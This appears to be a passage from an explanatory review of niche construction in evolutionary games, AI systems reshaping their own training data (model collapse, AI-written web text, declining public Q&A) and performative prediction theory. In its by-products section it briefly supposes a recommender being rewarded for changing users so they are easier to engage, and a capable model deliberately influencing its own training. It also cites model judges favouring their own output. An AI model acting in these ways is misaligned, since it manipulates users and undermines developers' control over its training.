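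Other models support the same conclusion. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, assume that the environment tracks the share of cooperators instantly, so n always equals x. With the payoffs that gave closed loops above, cooperators now spread when they make up less than half of the population and decline when they make up more, so the population settles at half cooperators. Other payoffs give two stable outcomes, but none can produce cycles, because the system has only one changing quantity.

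Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, describe a public goods game, in which group members may pay into a pool that is multiplied and then shared among the group. Cooperators' multiplier rises when their total earnings are too low relative to defectors' and falls when they are too high. In one example, groups have four members, cooperators' multiplier can vary between 1.5 and 3.5, defectors' multiplier stays at 1.5, and the rule aims for equal total earnings. Half of the players then cooperate at the rest point, which is stable only if ε exceeds 0.6.

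Tilman and colleagues find that a simple fishery never cycles between depletion, when fishers give up, and recovery, when they return. A fisher's profit depends on the stock and on that fisher's own effort, so switching to heavy fishing is worth the same whether or not others have switched. When heavy fishing is profitable only while stocks are high, the fishery settles at a mixture of light and heavy fishing, however quickly fishers switch relative to changes in the stock. Letting prices fall as the catch grows doesn't produce cycles either, because it affects all fishers alike. Cycles can appear if a fishing method becomes more efficient as more people use it and learn from one another, because fishers then gain more by switching after others have.

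Competition between grasses and legumes is a better candidate for cycles. Legumes house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air, and some of it leaks into the soil. Poor soil favours legumes, while enriched soil favours grasses, which use the nitrogen without having to support the bacteria. A species usually spreads more easily once it is common than when its first few plants are getting established, so following brings a larger advantage than leading. Since legumes also tend to limit how fast they lose nitrogen, Tilman and colleagues expect such meadows to be prone to cycles. They base this prediction on the model's conditions, not on a fit to field data.

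### Who benefits from what builders build

In the cases so far, a poor environment has favored cooperation. Many constructed resources instead benefit everyone nearby, including those who did no work. Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009), in *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*, consider organisms that can invest in construction or in reproduction. Free riders can put everything into reproducing and displace the builders, after which the resource declines too. As in the model by Lee and colleagues, the remedy is for builders to monopolize the benefits.

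A partial monopoly over a common pool can protect established builders without helping rare ones. Suppose building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the finished resource adds 10x for anyone with full access, where x is the share of builders in the population. If everyone has full access, free riders always get 1 more than builders. If free riders can reach only 80 per cent of the resource, builders get 10x − 1 and free riders get 8x, so builders do better only when they make up more than half of the population. Below that, there is too little resource for privileged access to make up for the payoff lost by building. Rare builders need some return from their own work, as a cooperator gets from a private patch.

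### Squirrels that dig decoy holes

Some niche construction protects its builder and removes others' reason to defect. *Constructed Games* (2026), a philosophy of science paper, bases a model on eastern grey squirrels, which bury nuts and steal one another's. In field and experimental work from 2008, Michael Steele and colleagues observed that a squirrel burying a nut often also digs and covers several empty holes. Squirrels did this more after losing nuts to thieves, and some thieves searched the empty holes.

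In the model, each of two squirrels has a nut worth b = 2, and a stealing trip lowers the thief's payoff by c = 1. Without decoys, two honest squirrels get 2 each and two thieves get 1 each. A thief that meets an honest squirrel gets 3 and leaves its victim with 0. Stealing is therefore better whatever the other squirrel does, so thieves take over the population.

Digging decoy holes lowers a squirrel's payoff by a = 0.1, and to begin with, decoys always foil thieves. There are now four types of squirrel, because each may steal or not and dig decoys or not. In the simulation, honest diggers soon take over. Once there are no thieves around, honest squirrels that dig no decoys earn 2 while diggers earn 1.9, so the diggers are gradually replaced. That makes stealing profitable again. Thieves reappear, diggers return in response, and the cycle repeats, with most of the population honest most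 of the time. The diggers make every squirrel safer, including the free riders that dig no decoys and eventually displace them.

The cycle follows from two rules. Decoys save a nut worth 2 whenever the other squirrel steals, so digging them is worthwhile if more than 5 per cent of squirrels are thieves (a/b). A theft gains 2 but only from a squirrel without decoys, so stealing is worthwhile if fewer than half of the squirrels dig. If n is the share of squirrels without decoys, the cycle is almost the same as in the model of Weitz and colleagues, since many unprotected nuts favour defection and few favour honesty. The main difference is the rest point, where 95 per cent of squirrels are honest, compared with a third cooperators in the Weitz model. The share is higher because digging decoys takes so little effort relative to the value of a nut. When digging decoys takes more effort than a stealing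 trip, the population also spends long periods dominated by thieves that dig decoys.

The cycle looks much the same if the decoys work only 75 per cent of the time, and cooperation survives as long as they work more than half of the time. Below that, a thief gains more on average from stealing than it loses by making the trip, even if every other squirrel digs.

The paper also answers an objection, which it credits to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that every evolutionary game is already a model of niche construction. A strategy's payoff in these games depends on how common the other strategies are, so each strategy changes the selection acting on the rest as it spreads. The paper replies that such games contain at most one narrow form of niche construction, in which players alter only the mix of players, and that they leave out changes to the surroundings that determine the payoffs.

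The distinction is sound, but the squirrels are an awkward illustration of it. The four types play a game with fixed payoffs that depend only on which two squirrels meet, and no hole lasts beyond the encounter. The model is therefore an ordinary frequency-dependent game with more strategies. A model whose environment has its own state avoids this objection more clearly. In the loop described earlier, a third of the players cooperate both when n is 0.1 and when it is 0.9, but selection favours cooperators in the first case and defectors in the second, so you can't predict which way the population will go from the mix of players alone.

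### When the resource stays local

Most shared environments are only partly mixed. Fish move around, for example, but a heavily fished bay recovers more slowly than the open sea. Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, simulated 10,000 individuals on a 100 by 100 grid, where each site had its own resource level. A randomly chosen individual played one of its four neighbours, and its chance of reproducing depended on both strategies and on the average resource level of the two sites. In different runs, resources stayed where they were, spread gradually or evened out instantly across the grid.

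When resources stayed put, cooperators spread outwards in a circular wave, and defectors invaded the rich ground they left behind. When resources spread gradually, small groups of cooperators moved around the grid with their resources, and defectors pursued them. A lasting oscillating tragedy appeared only when resources evened out instantly. In that case, a single large cluster of cooperators grew and shrank in ever wider swings until it died out. Lasting, grid-wide cycles in these simulations therefore depended on all players sharing one resource level, even though they still interacted only with their neighbours.

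In Chen, Guan and Wu (2024), *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, local resources likewise end the oscillation, as long as players' strategies change those resources quickly enough. On square grids, clusters form on their own and make the system even more stable.

However, having fewer neighbours does not always protect a shared environment. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) finds that the best neighbourhood size depends on the payoffs and on how quickly cooperators repair damage. Where the population could end up cooperating or defecting, larger neighbourhoods may do more to save the environment if repair is fast compared with degradation, and smaller ones do better if it is slow. Where cooperators and defectors coexist, larger neighbourhoods are better if being the first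 to defect in a rich environment brings a much larger gain than joining others who already defect.

In the model by Betz and colleagues, where every link between two players has its own environment, having few neighbours can damp cycles and also stop the outcome from depending on how a population starts. In one setting where all 1,000 players could meet, populations that began with 20 per cent cooperators or fewer ended up all defecting, and those that began with 40 per cent or more ended up all cooperating. With only ten neighbours each, cooperation increased even from a start of 1 per cent. With four neighbours, populations headed for an intermediate level of cooperation from every starting point, so even those that began with many cooperators did not reach full cooperation.

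Those results come from varying the number of neighbours under one set of payoffs, not from comparing local with global feedback directly. Zhong, Ding and Chen made that comparison in 2026. According to Betz and colleagues, it showed that the average number of neighbours, and how unevenly a network distributes them, can alter how strategies and the environment change together.

### When feedback eases the dilemma

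For environments that regrow or decay, the two incentives to lead are the best guide to the long-run outcome, because they determine whether a population that all behaves alike can stay that way. Tilman and colleagues find four cases:

| Does it pay to lead restraint in a poor environment? | Does it pay to lead exploitation of a rich one? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | Yes | A steady mixture, or a cycle if following pays enough and the environment is slow |
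| **Yes** | No | Universal restraint is stable, though a mixture or a cycle may persist from some starting points |
| **No** | Yes | Universal exploitation is stable, though a mixture or a cycle may persist from some starting points |
| **No** | No | Universal restraint or universal exploitation, depending on the start |

Feedback relaxes a dilemma most reliably when the first player to show restraint in a ruined environment gains by it. Feedback then prevents exploiters from taking over permanently, and if the first player to exploit a rich environment would lose by it, universal restraint can last. Feedback makes matters worse when the first player to exploit a rich environment gains but the first to stop exploiting a poor one does not. Exploiters would have kept the rich conditions in a fixed environment, but with feedback they can lose them permanently.

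A slow environment is not always harmful. In one example from Tilman and colleagues, universal restraint is a stable state, but a mixture also persists from many starting points when the environment changes quickly. When the environment is somewhat slower, a cycle replaces the mixture. When it is slower still, the cycle disappears and every starting mixture ends in universal restraint.

Spatial structure can also change these rules. Weitz and colleagues find that a population without spatial structure averts the tragedy only if there is an incentive to cooperate in a poor environment even when everyone else defects. Lin and Weitz find that a population on their grid can sometimes avert it without that incentive, as long as cooperating is the better choice when others cooperate. Neighbouring cooperators can then support one another while defectors dominate elsewhere. But where cooperating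 in a poor environment is the better choice only if others defect, the grid narrows the range of payoffs that avert the tragedy.

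## How do AI systems alter their own data and surroundings?

Developers of language models collect much of their training data from the same public web pages. AI systems alter that data because their output enters later training sets and their availability affects how much people write in public. Developers also use models to write, select and grade training material. Deployed AI systems change the people and workplaces that supply their next inputs.

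### Model output in later training data

A language model learns the statistical patterns in a large collection of text and produces new text with similar patterns. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models repeatedly train on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeatedly training on model output indiscriminately makes rare kinds of example disappear.

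Suppose a collection holds ten texts, nine about common diseases and one about a rare disease. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes ten new texts, each with a 10 per cent chance of covering the rare disease. A second model learns only from the new texts and writes ten more, and so on.

1. The first model writes nothing about the rare disease with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.
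2. If that happens, the second model gives the rare disease a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.
3. If the rare disease survives, it may take up one text in ten, or two or three, and the next round puts it at risk again. By the end of the second round, it has vanished with a probability of 51 per cent.
4. Eventually only one topic remains. The rare disease disappears with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise it displaces everything else.

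These models lose rare topics by chance, not because of any bias against them. Chance also removed the rarer strategy from some of the populations that Betz and colleagues simulated.

One measure of variety is the probability that two texts by the same model cover different topics. It starts at 18 per cent and on average falls by a tenth of its value each round, reaching about 6 per cent after ten rounds. In a collection of a thousand texts, it would fall by only a thousandth of its value each round.

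Now suppose every model learns from the ten human texts and everything written since. The second model has 20 texts and the third has 30. The rare disease cannot vanish, because the original text about it stays in the collection. Each new batch is also a smaller part of the whole, so its chance errors matter less. Average variety never falls below about 17 per cent. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by letting synthetic (model-made) data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing it.

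Fresh human data also helps. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the data for each round follow

q = α p_data + (1 − α) p_model,

where p_data is the distribution of real data, p_model is the distribution of the current model's output, and α is the proportion of fresh real data. If α were one half in the disease example, the rare disease would make up about 5 per cent of the next round's data even after a model had lost it.

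Numerical data can lose variety too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a result in which each model fits a bell curve to its predecessor's output, and the spread of the curve shrinks to zero. The centre of the curve also wanders away from the true average. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the limitless growth in expected error to this wandering rather than to the lost variety.

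Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which helps explain why researchers disagree about how serious it is. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. In Shumailov and colleagues' test of a small language model, error on real text also rose over several rounds of training on the model's own output, then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Later versions also produced passages that the original would never have generated.

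Many of the most alarming results assume that developers discard all earlier data after each round, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. But synthetic data can still do harm when developers keep some human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the proportion of real data is high enough, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. These findings are compatible with the benefits of accumulating data, since a model can stop getting worse but remain worse than one trained only on human data.

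Recent work looks for remedies beyond adding human data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training objective so that a model ignores words it already predicts with high confidence, which are more likely to come from another model. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume the developer controls the whole loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels for it. A developer who collects pages from the web often has none of these.

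The loop also connects different lines of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies models that learn from one another's output, some of it several generations old. A change that one company's model makes to the web may therefore affect a rival's model first.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training data, and corrected for the errors of two AI detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

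Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but put the share of English-language pages written with AI in July 2026 at 10 per cent rather than 33 per cent. Much of the gap probably arises because Bestvater and colleagues counted pages on which the detector found significant signs of AI authorship, whereas Visokay and colleagues also allowed for AI text that the detectors had missed. The true share is therefore much less certain than the trend, which rises steeply in both studies. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

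AI's share of all pages could keep rising even if its share of new pages stopped growing. As long as AI's share is higher among new pages than among existing ones, each year's pages raise the overall share. Visokay and colleagues mention an analysis by the company Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026.

AI text is less common on institutional and well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 30 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites but 11.6 per cent from the most connected ones. A developer can therefore take in less AI text by giving more weight to well-connected sites, though these contain some too. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports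 that detectors set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of older articles flagged over 5 per cent of new English ones.

These changes can last a long time, because Common Crawl publishes each scan of the web as an open archive. The archives also preserve text from before 2022, almost all of it written by humans. Developers can always return to that older text, but it contains nothing about later events.

### What people stop writing in public

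When a programmer asks a chatbot a question, nobody writes a public answer that a later model could learn from. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that the release of ChatGPT reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by 16 per cent. The study compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable.

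The decline since then has been far larger. Stack Overflow received 1,336,266 new questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). In July 2026 it received 1,442, or 0.7 per cent of its monthly peak in 2014.

Chatbots are only one cause of the fall in questions. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number was already falling before late 2022, and that moderators went on strike in 2023. But the earlier decline was much slower. PPC Land's annual totals fell by 29 per cent from 2018 to 2022, then by 41 per cent in 2023, 49 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025.

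The mix of questions has changed too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in subjects the site already had plenty of material on, which models had therefore probably learned best.

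These are shares, but the number of advanced questions almost certainly fell. If the same shares held across the whole site, it received roughly 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and 1,800 in December 2025. A larger share of questions is now about what models handle badly, but people post far fewer of them in this public forum.

Other sites have not followed the same pattern. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

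Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects as large as those in the published studies, because different types of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Some earlier estimates may therefore reflect old trends rather than the effect of chatbots. But their main comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet started using chatbots, so it cannot rule out a later decline.

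The evidence that AI affects Wikipedia is clearer for reading than for writing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. The feature reduced visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles by about 5 per cent relative to the German and French versions, most of whose readers did not yet have it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported a fall of roughly 8 per cent in human page views in 2025, in a statement quoted by FlowingData (2025). The foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers.

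Studies of editing have had mixed results so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that edits to new articles changed little if the articles resembled ChatGPT's output and increased if they didn't. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found that edits to the pages where volunteers set policy and organise their work fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to edits to articles.

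Where chatbots do reduce public writing, every developer loses that text, including those whose models had no part in the decline. The loss can also outlast the model that caused it, because a site's contributors may not come back and developers cannot later collect the answers that went unwritten. The chatbot's developer still receives questions that people would otherwise have posted publicly, and may be able to learn from these private conversations while rivals cannot.

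### Training material that models make

Developers also deliberately train models on model output. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such methods. In one, STaR, a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter keeps those that lead to correct answers, and the developer trains the model on them. The filter makes this very different from the disease example, where each model learned from everything its predecessor wrote. *SynthSentry* cites evidence that training on synthetic data can keep improving a model when something reliable checks the data.

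In other methods, models also create the training tasks. In Absolute Zero, a model invents reasoning tasks, and a program checks them by running code. R-Zero trains two models in turn, a Challenger that sets tasks and a Solver that attempts them. The tasks change as the Solver improves.

Models can also help build entire training environments. These are simulated settings, such as a website or a collection of program files, where an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) acts and receives rewards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes automatically generated environments that run either on ordinary program code or on a neural network that predicts what happens next.

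Some of these environments adjust the difficulty of their tasks to the agent's current ability. A fixed set of exercises is often too hard at first and too easy later, so it teaches little at either stage. Li and colleagues find that developers have well-established ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but researchers know less about how to judge its variety, complexity and realism. An agent could therefore do well in environments that pass every check and still be badly prepared for real work.

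When no program can check an answer, developers often use a model as the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can steer training away from its intended goal. A judge's bias toward its own output may be one source of error. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to score their own output above texts that human raters consider equally good. They studied models as evaluators, so their results do not establish that this bias has affected the training of models in use.

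The effect of such a preference could accumulate if developers relied on it to choose training data. Suppose half of a collection is in the judge's own style, and the judge keeps those texts 1.5 times as often as others. If each new model reproduces the mix it learned from, the share in that style rises to 60 per cent after one round, 69 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. A larger collection would slow the chance losses in the disease example, but it would not slow this shift, because the judge's bias stays the same however many texts it evaluates.

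The model that made the material, or its successor, is usually the first system exposed to these changes. A developer can also train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's output, so the effects may reach a different system. The material stays in use until the developer replaces it. Developers choose the method and the checks, but people may never look at most of the individual examples.

### Users who respond to deployed systems

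A recommender learns from what users choose, and its suggestions then influence what they choose next. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a potentially endless feedback loop. A recommender's later training data thus depend on which version the developer deployed. Mathematicians write this dependence as a distribution map.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. In an experiment on Twitter, now called X, some users saw the newest posts first while others saw a personalised selection. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from it than left-wing ones. Measuring the whole loop would also require data on how users responded and how the platform then retrained its recommender. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outsiders usually see users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded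 them, and do not know how often platforms retrain.

Researchers therefore study the full loop mostly through models and simulations. Pedreschi and colleagues describe work by Ensign and colleagues on software that predicts where crime will occur. Police go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they discover there become new data for the software.

In a simplified version, two districts have equal crime rates, but one starts with 11 recorded crimes and the other with 10. If police always go to the district with more recorded crimes and discover one crime a day, the count after 30 days is 41 to 10, although the crime rates have not changed. Ensign and colleagues' remedy makes the software less likely to send police back to a district as the crimes they discover there are added to its data.

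People also pick up language from AI systems. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a study of 740,000 hours of recorded speech in which words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after ChatGPT's release. Even text that people write unaided may therefore carry traces of earlier models, and filtering AI-written pages from training data would not remove them.

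Some people also behave differently because they know that a system is learning from them. *Role Reversals* describes another study in which participants decided whether to accept a split of money. Those who thought their decisions would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves, and they continued to do so after the training ended.

Organisations and other algorithms also respond. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pricing algorithms that learn against one another and arrive at higher prices without communicating. It also describes a hypothetical case, for which it reports no measurements, in which radiologists increasingly confirm an AI's suggestions and the AI learns from their confirmations, so that both come to miss the same errors.

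The changes a recommender makes in its users usually affect its successor, and may also affect rival services with the same users. A change in what someone watches could reverse within days, while a change in vocabulary or professional skill may last for years. Developers decide when to retrain a system, although some systems update with little or no human oversight.

### Coding agents and the files they leave behind

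A coding agent edits a program's files and may also keep notes for later sessions. It reads both when it next works on the program. Liu and colleagues divide an agent's situation into the model, the environment it works in, and a harness of memory, tools and procedures around the model. The notes are part of the harness and the files are part of the environment, so both can change what the agent does without changing the model's parameters.

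An agent might wrongly record that a failing test is harmless, then ignore the test in later sessions until someone corrected the note. A badly organised file could also make every later change harder, including changes by a rival company's agent or a human. Liu and colleagues warn that noisy or biased records can lead to bad updates, and that successive changes can interfere with one another and reduce an agent's abilities.

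An agent that changes files can encounter its own changes within minutes, and those changes last as long as the files do. A programmer may review the agent's code before accepting it, but the agent can also reread its own notes without anyone checking them. Developers can add ordinary training to this process. Liu and colleagues describe two methods, Memory-R1 and AgeMem, that train a model to decide what to store, update and retrieve.

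### By-products and rewarded changes

Training encourages a system to alter its data or surroundings only if doing so improves its training score. A chatbot's training does not usually reward it for filling the web with text or drawing people away from a forum, so both are by-products of people using it. By contrast, R-Zero trains its Challenger to choose tasks, and Memory-R1 trains an agent to choose what to record.

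Recommenders can fall into either group. Trivedi and colleagues describe political polarisation as a by-product of recommenders that succeed in keeping users engaged. But if training also counts later engagement, it could reward a recommender for changing users in ways that make them easier to engage. Experiments have tested whether learning algorithms exploit such opportunities. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately try to influence its own training.

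| Route | Who makes the change | Who meets it | How long it lasts | Does a developer stand between change and learning? | By-product or rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output enters training data** | Models and the people who publish their text | Successors and rivals | Years, in web archives | Yes, but filters miss some AI text | By-product |
| **People write less in public** | Popular chatbots together | Successors and rivals | Possibly permanent | Yes, but a developer cannot collect text that nobody wrote | By-product |
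| **Models make training material** | Developers, using models | The same model, its successor or a student model | Until the developer replaces the material | Yes, though often without checking each example | Intended by developers, and sometimes rewarded |
| **Deployed systems change users and workplaces** | Recommenders, chatbots and coding agents | The same system, its successor and rivals | Minutes to years | Usually for retraining, but not always when an agent reads its own files | Mostly by-product, but training can reward it |

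## How is a model that shifts its own data described mathematically?

Machine learning theory usually assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source, whatever the model predicts. This assumption can fail in lending. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and describe their effect with a distribution map, a function D(θ) giving the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ.

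Let z be an example from the data and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on it, the number that training reduces. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the model's answers and the data it faces. A model can therefore be best in two senses:

- A **performatively stable** model has the lowest loss on the data it induces, taking those data as given. Retraining on them returns the same model.
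- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk, which makes it the best choice once its influence on the data counts too.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers. The data from a stable model contain no sign that another model would do better, even if one would.

### Effort and response

Suppose a system puts effort θ into serving its users, and z measures how well they respond. Its payoff is θz − θ²/2. The first term makes effort more valuable when users respond well, and the second is a penalty that rises more steeply as effort increases. Effort also improves the response, which averages 1 + 0.25θ. The loss is the negative of the payoff.

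Retraining treats the latest average response, z, as fixed. The payoff is then highest at θ = z, so each round sets effort equal to the last response. With no effort, the response is 1, so the first round sets effort to 1. This raises the response to 1.25, so effort rises to 1.25 in the next round and 1.3125 in the one after. Effort converges to 4/3, where it equals the response and the payoff is 8/9.

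A system that accounts for its influence on z replaces z with 1 + 0.25θ and maximises θ − θ²/4. It chooses an effort of θ = 2, which gives a payoff of 1.

Retraining would not keep effort at 2. The average response there is 1.5, and on those data an effort of 1.5 appears to earn 1.125. But cutting effort to 1.5 lowers the response to 1.375, so the system earns only 0.94. Further rounds repeat this error until effort is back at 4/3.

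Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a change in performative risk into learning, or doing better on the current data, and steering, or making the data more favourable. Going from 4/3 to 2 lowers the payoff by 2/9 on the old data, but the better response then adds 3/9. Both systems cause an auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. The retrained system adapts to the shift it happens to cause, while the other takes the shift into account when choosing and accepts a loss on current data to create better conditions.

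Steering can mean less effort. If effort annoyed users, so that the response was 1 − 0.25θ, retraining would settle at an effort of 0.8, while a system that counted its influence would choose 0.67. If the response were instead 1 + 0.6θ, retraining would still settle, at 2.5, but the payoff with influence included would be θ + 0.1θ². That payoff keeps rising with effort, so a system that counted its influence would push effort as high as it was allowed to.

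Optimal models are also harder to find than stable ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it induces. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have induced.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

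ε < μ/β.

They write γ for the constant μ. The three constants are:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** If two models' parameters differ by 1, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. In the effort example, where a change in effort shifts every response equally, ε is 0.25.
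- **β, the smoothness of the loss.** Training follows the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. That slope changes by at most β when an example changes by 1, or when the parameters do. In the example the slope is θ − z, so β is 1.
- **μ, the strong convexity of the loss.** This is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. When it is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a shift in the data cannot move the best model far. In the example it is 1.

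A change of 1 in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which moves the best model by at most εβ/μ. If εβ/μ is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point. In the example it is 0.25, and the gap to the stable point of 4/3 shrinks from 1/3 to 1/12 to 1/48. If the response were 1 + θ, εβ/μ would be 1 and effort would go from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and keep rising.

Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. The prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining, and no stable model exists. Outcomes jump in this way whenever people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils with predicted scores below a cut-off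 receive extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Repeated retraining can also fail to settle when the model influences the data only weakly. In another case from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear in θ, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Each deployment shifts the data only slightly, but that is enough to move the best model to the opposite end every time.

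If the loss is strongly convex, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/μ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point changes by 1. In the example, if effort can range from 0 to 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3. The bound does not hold in general, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so neither the convergence theorem nor this bound directly covers language models or most modern recommenders.

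### Data that carry traces of earlier models

The basic distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data each time, whatever came in between. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous data. In one version,

D_t = (1 − δ)D_{t−1} + δD(θ_t),

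where D_t is the distribution in round t and δ is the share of the data that responds to the latest model. The influence of older models fades but never quite disappears.

A new system inherits part of the response to its predecessor, which is the counterpart of ecological inheritance. Suppose δ is one half in the effort example, and a system has kept its effort at 2 long enough for the average response to settle at 1.5. Its developer then replaces it with a system that only retrains. The successor starts with an effort of 1.5 and earns 1.03, more than its predecessor ever earned at a settled response, because half of the response still reflects the predecessor's effort. It earns 0.98 in the next round, and its payoff then declines towards 8/9. Similarly, when patches degraded slowly in the model by Hauert and colleagues, defectors benefited from what earlier cooperators had left behind.

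In the stateful version, a model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model is best for the distribution and deploying it leaves the distribution unchanged. Retraining is certain to reach such a pair if ε(1 + β/μ) < 1, where ε now also limits how strongly the new data depend on the old. When β and μ are equal, this condition requires ε to be below 1/2, whereas the basic version only requires it to be below 1. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss once the data have settled under it, which excludes temporary gains like the successor's 1.03.

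Memory can also arise when people learn about a new model late. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, one responding to the bank's current model and the others to models one and two rounds old. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received about 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one. When the bank waited for every group to catch up before retraining, the gap was still 2.1 per cent. In some settings, waiting reduced the number of retraining rounds the bank needed, but it always took longer overall.

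### Drift, few deployments and inherited errors

Users' tastes also change for reasons unrelated to any model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not influence and α_t is its share of the data in round t. Retraining now keeps up with a moving stable point if ε < μ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least half of the data come from outside, the model's influence can be twice as strong as before.

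The remaining error depends on how much the stable point moves. Suppose half of the responses in the effort example come from outside and alternate between averages of 1 and 2. The stable effort then alternates between 1.14 and 1.71. Retraining always uses data from the previous round, so it eventually gives 1.65 when the stable effort is 1.14, and 1.21 when the stable effort is 1.71.

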